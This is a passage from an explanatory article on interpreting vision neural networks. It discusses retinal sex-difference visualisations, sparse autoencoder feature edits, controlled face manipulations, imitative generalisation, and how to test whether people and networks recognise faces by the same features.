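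The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. They measured 100 new photographs and found nine of the differences, then measured another 400 and confirmed five. If none of the 14 were real, fewer than one on average would pass even a single test at the usual 5% level, so the pictures did contain information. Men's eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more nodes (points where branches join). The vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

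However, the visualisations consistently made the optic disc more prominent in men, but the researchers could not confirm any difference in its size, brightness or sharpness. Perhaps the disc stands out because its surroundings are darker. The researchers also tried various settings for the visualisations and kept those that gave the most interpretable results, so the pictures may make the evidence look clearer than it is.

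These measurements show how eyes differ, but not necessarily which differences the network uses. Given one man's eye and one woman's, the network would score the man's as more male about 73% of the time on one collection of photographs and 66% on another. It may have made some of its mistakes because it relied on sharp-edged discs.

Real photographs can mislead too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) searched DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without captions, for a feature that responds to Brazil. They found one that responded to Brazilian scenes, but the pictures that activated it most in a large photo collection were of lamps. Anyone who had seen only the Brazilian scenes would have named the feature "Brazil" and wrongly predicted that it would not respond to lamps.

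Saliency maps are most useful when a network relies on a part of the image that it shouldn't. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, mention a network that could recognise horses by a watermark on the horse pictures in its collection. A map that highlighted the watermark would reveal this immediately.

### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

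Good predictions can come from the wrong feature, as Tom's did, if that feature usually occurs together with the right one. Changing one feature at a time can separate them. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, using a 3D face model based on scans of 872 people. The model stores a face's shape separately from its texture (the colouring of its surface), so the researchers could change either one without changing the other.

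In one study, researchers trained a network on almost 16 million pictures of 2,000 invented people, and it named the right person in over 99.9% of new pictures. They then randomly changed the shape or texture of two of these people's faces. The network still got every picture right when the shape changed, but its accuracy dropped by about 55% when the texture changed. To human viewers, however, changing the shape produced a slightly different person, while changing the texture did not.

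The researchers then distorted the shapes much more, until the faces looked grotesque. The network still gave the faces their original names 97% of the time for one person and 94% for the other. Someone who assumed that the network recognised faces as she did would have got almost all of these predictions wrong.

The result is less surprising given that the network had to choose one of 2,000 names and could not answer "nobody". With the texture unchanged, the original person may have been the closest match. The researchers also tested only two people, and a random change to the texture is not necessarily as large as a random change to the shape.

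They also measured which parts of a face affected the network's score. These included the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead for one person, and the shape of the cheeks for the other. So the jaw can affect a network's score without changing its answer, and it may matter for one person but not another.

Few generators allow changes as clean as these. Most learn which features go together in their training photographs, so a step through the latent space that moves the eyebrows closer together may also widen the jaw or thicken the beard. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) point out that StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than a 3D model but doesn't allow direct control of pose and lighting. A program that looks for the quickest way to increase a network's output makes the problem worse,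 because it changes every feature that increases it.

Sometimes researchers can cancel the unwanted changes. Suppose step A narrows the gap between the eyebrows by 4 units and widens the jaw by 2, while step B narrows the gap by 1 and widens the jaw by 2. Taking step A and undoing step B narrows the gap by 3 and leaves the jaw alone. But this cancels only the changes they thought to measure. To find others, researchers can ask people who don't know the purpose of the experiment to list every difference they see between the two pictures. A control picture, in which an unrelated feature changes by a similar amount, shows how much the system's answer would shift after any change of that size.

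Researchers can also change a feature inside the network instead of the picture, as SCOUT did when it added baldness to an embedding. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an embedding perfectly, so using the rebuilt version would change the output even without an edit. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by saving the difference between the original and rebuilt embeddings and adding it back after the edit.

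For example, an autoencoder might rebuild the toy portrait (2, 2, 1) as 1.9 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 1). The result is (1.9, 1.9, 0.8), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). Removing the (1, 1, 0) feature gives (0, 0, 0.8), and adding back the remainder gives (0.1, 0.1, 1.0). The portrait's similarity to Holt falls from 0.89 to 0.76. Without the remainder, it would have fallen to 0.67, and a researcher would have wrongly attributed the extra drop to the feature instead of the autoencoder's error.

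*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) adds controls to this kind of experiment, using a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. It compares removing a chosen feature with removing a random one, and compares blurring the part of the picture where the feature is strongest with blurring a random part. For example, if removing a "landing gear" feature lowers the score for the right aircraft by 2 points and removing a random feature lowers it by 1.9, the landing gear feature explains almost nothing about how the network identified the aircraft.

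A feature inside a network can mix several visual properties, just as a change made by a generator can. One of Sharma's features responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines, and the pictures that activated it most all showed Boeing 737s. If removing the feature lowered the probability the network assigned to "737", the landing gear would be only one possible reason.

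### Teaching the explanation to somebody else

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could use the differences they had found. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs to pick the man's eye from each of 100 pairs. Participants then trained for about 15 minutes. They saw a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, then practised on 50 pairs, learning the right answer after each one. Finally, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

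| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Others | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and improved by about the same amount. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. The researchers compare this to chick sexing, where the hard part was also finding the cue rather than applying it.

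However, everyone received both the description and the practice, so the experiment does not show how much the description contributed. The measurements give some reason to suspect that practice helped. In the 400 confirming photographs, men's eyes averaged 349 nodes and women's averaged 333, but individuals varied so much that in a pair of one man's eye and one woman's, the man's would have more nodes only about 58% of the time. Someone who combined all five confirmed differences perfectly would be right about 65% of the time if the differences were unrelated. They are related, since vessels with more nodes also tend to have more branches, so the true figure is probably lower.

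Yet the participants scored 66%. Perhaps they noticed something during practice that the description left out. They may also have judged the vessels better than the software could measure them, or the test may have used unusually clear pictures. Testing one group that only practised and another that only heard the description would help to separate the effects of the two. Biederman and Shiffrar's chick-sexing experiment was better in this respect because its participants received written instructions but no practice with feedback.

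The list of five differences is far from complete. Ipek Oruç, one of the researchers, says in Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that the remaining errors point to differences nobody has found yet. An earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million retinal photographs, could pick the man's eye from a pair of one man's and one woman's 97% of the time. The list may also depend on the patients, since *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that eyes damaged by diabetes may differ between the sexes in further ways.

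Delavari and colleagues looked for an explanation and then taught it. A proposal called *imitative generalisation* would instead choose an explanation by how well people do when they use it. Filan (2021) interviewed Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, about the proposal, which she developed by simplifying an idea of Paul Christiano's.

In Barnes's example, people have to recognise breeds of dog they don't know. They have some labelled pictures, but all the huskies in them happen to be standing on snow. An ordinary network might learn that a husky is a picture with a white lower half, and then fail when it sees a husky on grass. Under the proposal, a program searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that help them label the known pictures correctly. It gives each set of instructions the score

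log(plausibility) + the sum of log(chance that people give the right label) over all the pictures.

With ten labelled pictures and some invented figures, the scores might be:

| Instructions for spotting a husky | Plausibility | Chance of the right label for each picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog like a wolf | 0.1 | 0.9 | −3.4 |
| Any picture with a white lower half | 0.001 | 0.9 | −8.0 |
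| Any dog with pointed ears | 0.2 | 0.5 | −8.5 |

The snow rule works as well as the wolf rule on these pictures, but people find it much less plausible, so the wolf rule is chosen. People then use the wolf rule to label new pictures, including huskies on grass, and another network learns to imitate their labels.

If a developer simply rewards a model for correct answers and plausible explanations, the model doesn't have to use its explanations to reach its answers. In imitative generalisation, people have to use the explanation to label pictures. But an explanation can be useful for this and still be false. Clara's tip about the jaw would score highly on her batch of portraits because it is plausible and picks out the right faces, and people would not recognise it as false as easily as they would the snow rule.

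Barnes also recognises that words may not be enough. Explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing examples, and people who look for features they can describe may do worse than people who rely on unconscious recognition. She suggests adding diagrams, or giving people a network with notes on what each part detects, but the notes could be wrong too. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky", people would have to notice that it ignored the dog's ears, tail and coat, because the mistake would not show up in the labelled pictures. Barnes presents this as a research proposal with serious open questions, so it is not evidence that anyone can write such instructions for faces.

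### Whether two good judges use the same features

Delavari and colleagues found that their participants and their network ended up about equally accurate. This is weak evidence for their view that the participants may have learned everything the network had learned. Two judges who each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right will agree 68% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree more often than that, they may be using the same features, or some pictures may be hard for everyone.

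Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, compared people and a network more directly. They asked people which features mattered most for identifying particular individuals, then compared the answers with saliency maps from the network. But people can be wrong about which features they use, as Clara was, and saliency maps are vague.

Daube and colleagues avoided asking anyone for reasons. On each of 1,800 trials, 14 people saw six random faces from a 3D face model, chose the one most like a particular colleague of theirs, and rated the likeness from memory. The researchers then tried to predict each person's ratings in two ways, from the internal numbers of five networks and from the settings that the 3D model had used to draw the faces. They wanted to know how far the two predictions drew on the same information. A simple measure of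 this overlap is

information from shape + information from the network − information from both together.

Suppose that knowing a face's shape settings removes 0.30 units of uncertainty about a person's ratings, knowing the network's numbers removes 0.40, and knowing both removes 0.45. The overlap is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.25, so most of the information the shape settings give about the ratings is also in the network's numbers.

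The network that best predicted people's ratings had learned to redraw every face as seen from the front. In general, the better a network predicted the ratings, the more its information overlapped with the 3D shape. Adding the shape settings to the best network's numbers did not improve its predictions, which suggests that those numbers already contained the information people were using. The texture settings could not predict people's ratings at all. Xu and colleagues' network relied heavily on texture, so it and a person could both name a face correctly for different reasons.

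This finding may not apply to photographs, where the most important features Abudarham and Yovel found included hair colour and eye colour. The researchers also fitted a separate formula to each person's ratings, and each formula could pick out useful information whether or not the network used that information to recognise faces. A simple statistical summary of the pixels predicted the ratings almost as well as the best networks did.

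Other participants' ratings predicted a participant's ratings less well than the best networks did, so each participant seems to have judged in their own consistent way. An explanation of how viewers in general see Holt may therefore be wrong about how Clara does.

Guo and colleagues found that the choice of faces can hide differences between networks. They trained six networks with the same structure on different tasks, such as identifying people, redrawing pictures or recognising objects. They then had 864 people rank pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. With randomly chosen faces from a 3D model, all seen from the front, no network matched people's judgements significantly better than any other. The researchers then searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed, and on these, two of the six matched people's judgements clearly less well than the rest.

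The network that best matched people's judgments also changed with the kind of picture, so a network that judges one kind of face as people do may not do so with another. The network that had learned to identify people in real photographs did worse than four of the other five on 3D faces shown from different angles, even when the faces were randomly chosen. It beat all five on randomly chosen StyleGAN3 faces.

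### Holt's eyebrows and jaw

Suppose Ruth claims that viewers see Holt in a generated face because of its close-set eyebrows and wide jaw. She first confirms the likeness by showing the face to 100 new viewers, 80 of whom name Holt. She also decides in advance how to measure the eyebrows and jaw, because otherwise she could call almost any jaw wide after seeing the results.

To test predictions, Ruth generates 200 new faces, which have to include many with Holt's eyebrows and jaw but somebody else's nose and mouth, and many with the reverse. She asks viewers whether each face looks like Holt. Other people, who have never seen him, try to guess the viewers' answers. Ruth describes Holt's eyebrows and jaw to half of these guessers, and his nose and mouth, at equal length, to the other half. If the first group predicts no better than the second, her claim fails. If it does better, the improvement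 might still come from only one of her two features.

So she alters the original face and shows each version to 100 different viewers, since people who have already seen Holt in one version may look for him in the next. She adjusts the nose as a control, choosing a change that strangers to Holt rate as equally large. Her results might look like this:

| Change to the face | Viewers who name Holt |
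|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Nose reshaped | 76 |
| Jaw narrowed | 75 |
| Eyebrows moved apart | 30 |
| Jaw narrowed and eyebrows moved apart | 27 |

These figures refute the part of Ruth's claim about the jaw, because narrowing it made hardly more difference than reshaping the nose, but they don't refute the part about the eyebrows. Suppose instead that about 75 viewers had still named Holt after either change alone, but only 27 after both. Then either feature would have been enough to keep the likeness, and Ruth would have missed this by testing them only one at a time. She should also give Holt's eyebrows to faces that nobody takes for him. If viewers still don't see Holt, the likeness depends on both the eyebrows and something she hasn't named.

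For the transfer test, Ruth uses real photographs of Holt and of similar actors, because she knows who is in each one. She describes Holt's eyebrows to people who have never seen him, gives them no practice, and asks them to find him. If they do no better than people who were given a description of his nose, her description has failed. It may only be too vague, so she can add a drawing or a measurement and try again with new photographs. If it keeps failing, she may have found what produces the likeness in the generated face, but she has not put it into words that anyone else can use.

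Finally, she gives the altered faces to a recognition network that scored the original at 0.70 against Holt, with a match threshold of 0.5. If moving the eyebrows lowers the score to 0.45 and reshaping the nose lowers it only to 0.66, the network depends on the eyebrows too, at least for this face. If moving the eyebrows lowers the score only to 0.68, they would explain why people see Holt but not why the network reports a match, so she can't claim that the network and the viewers recognise him in the same way.
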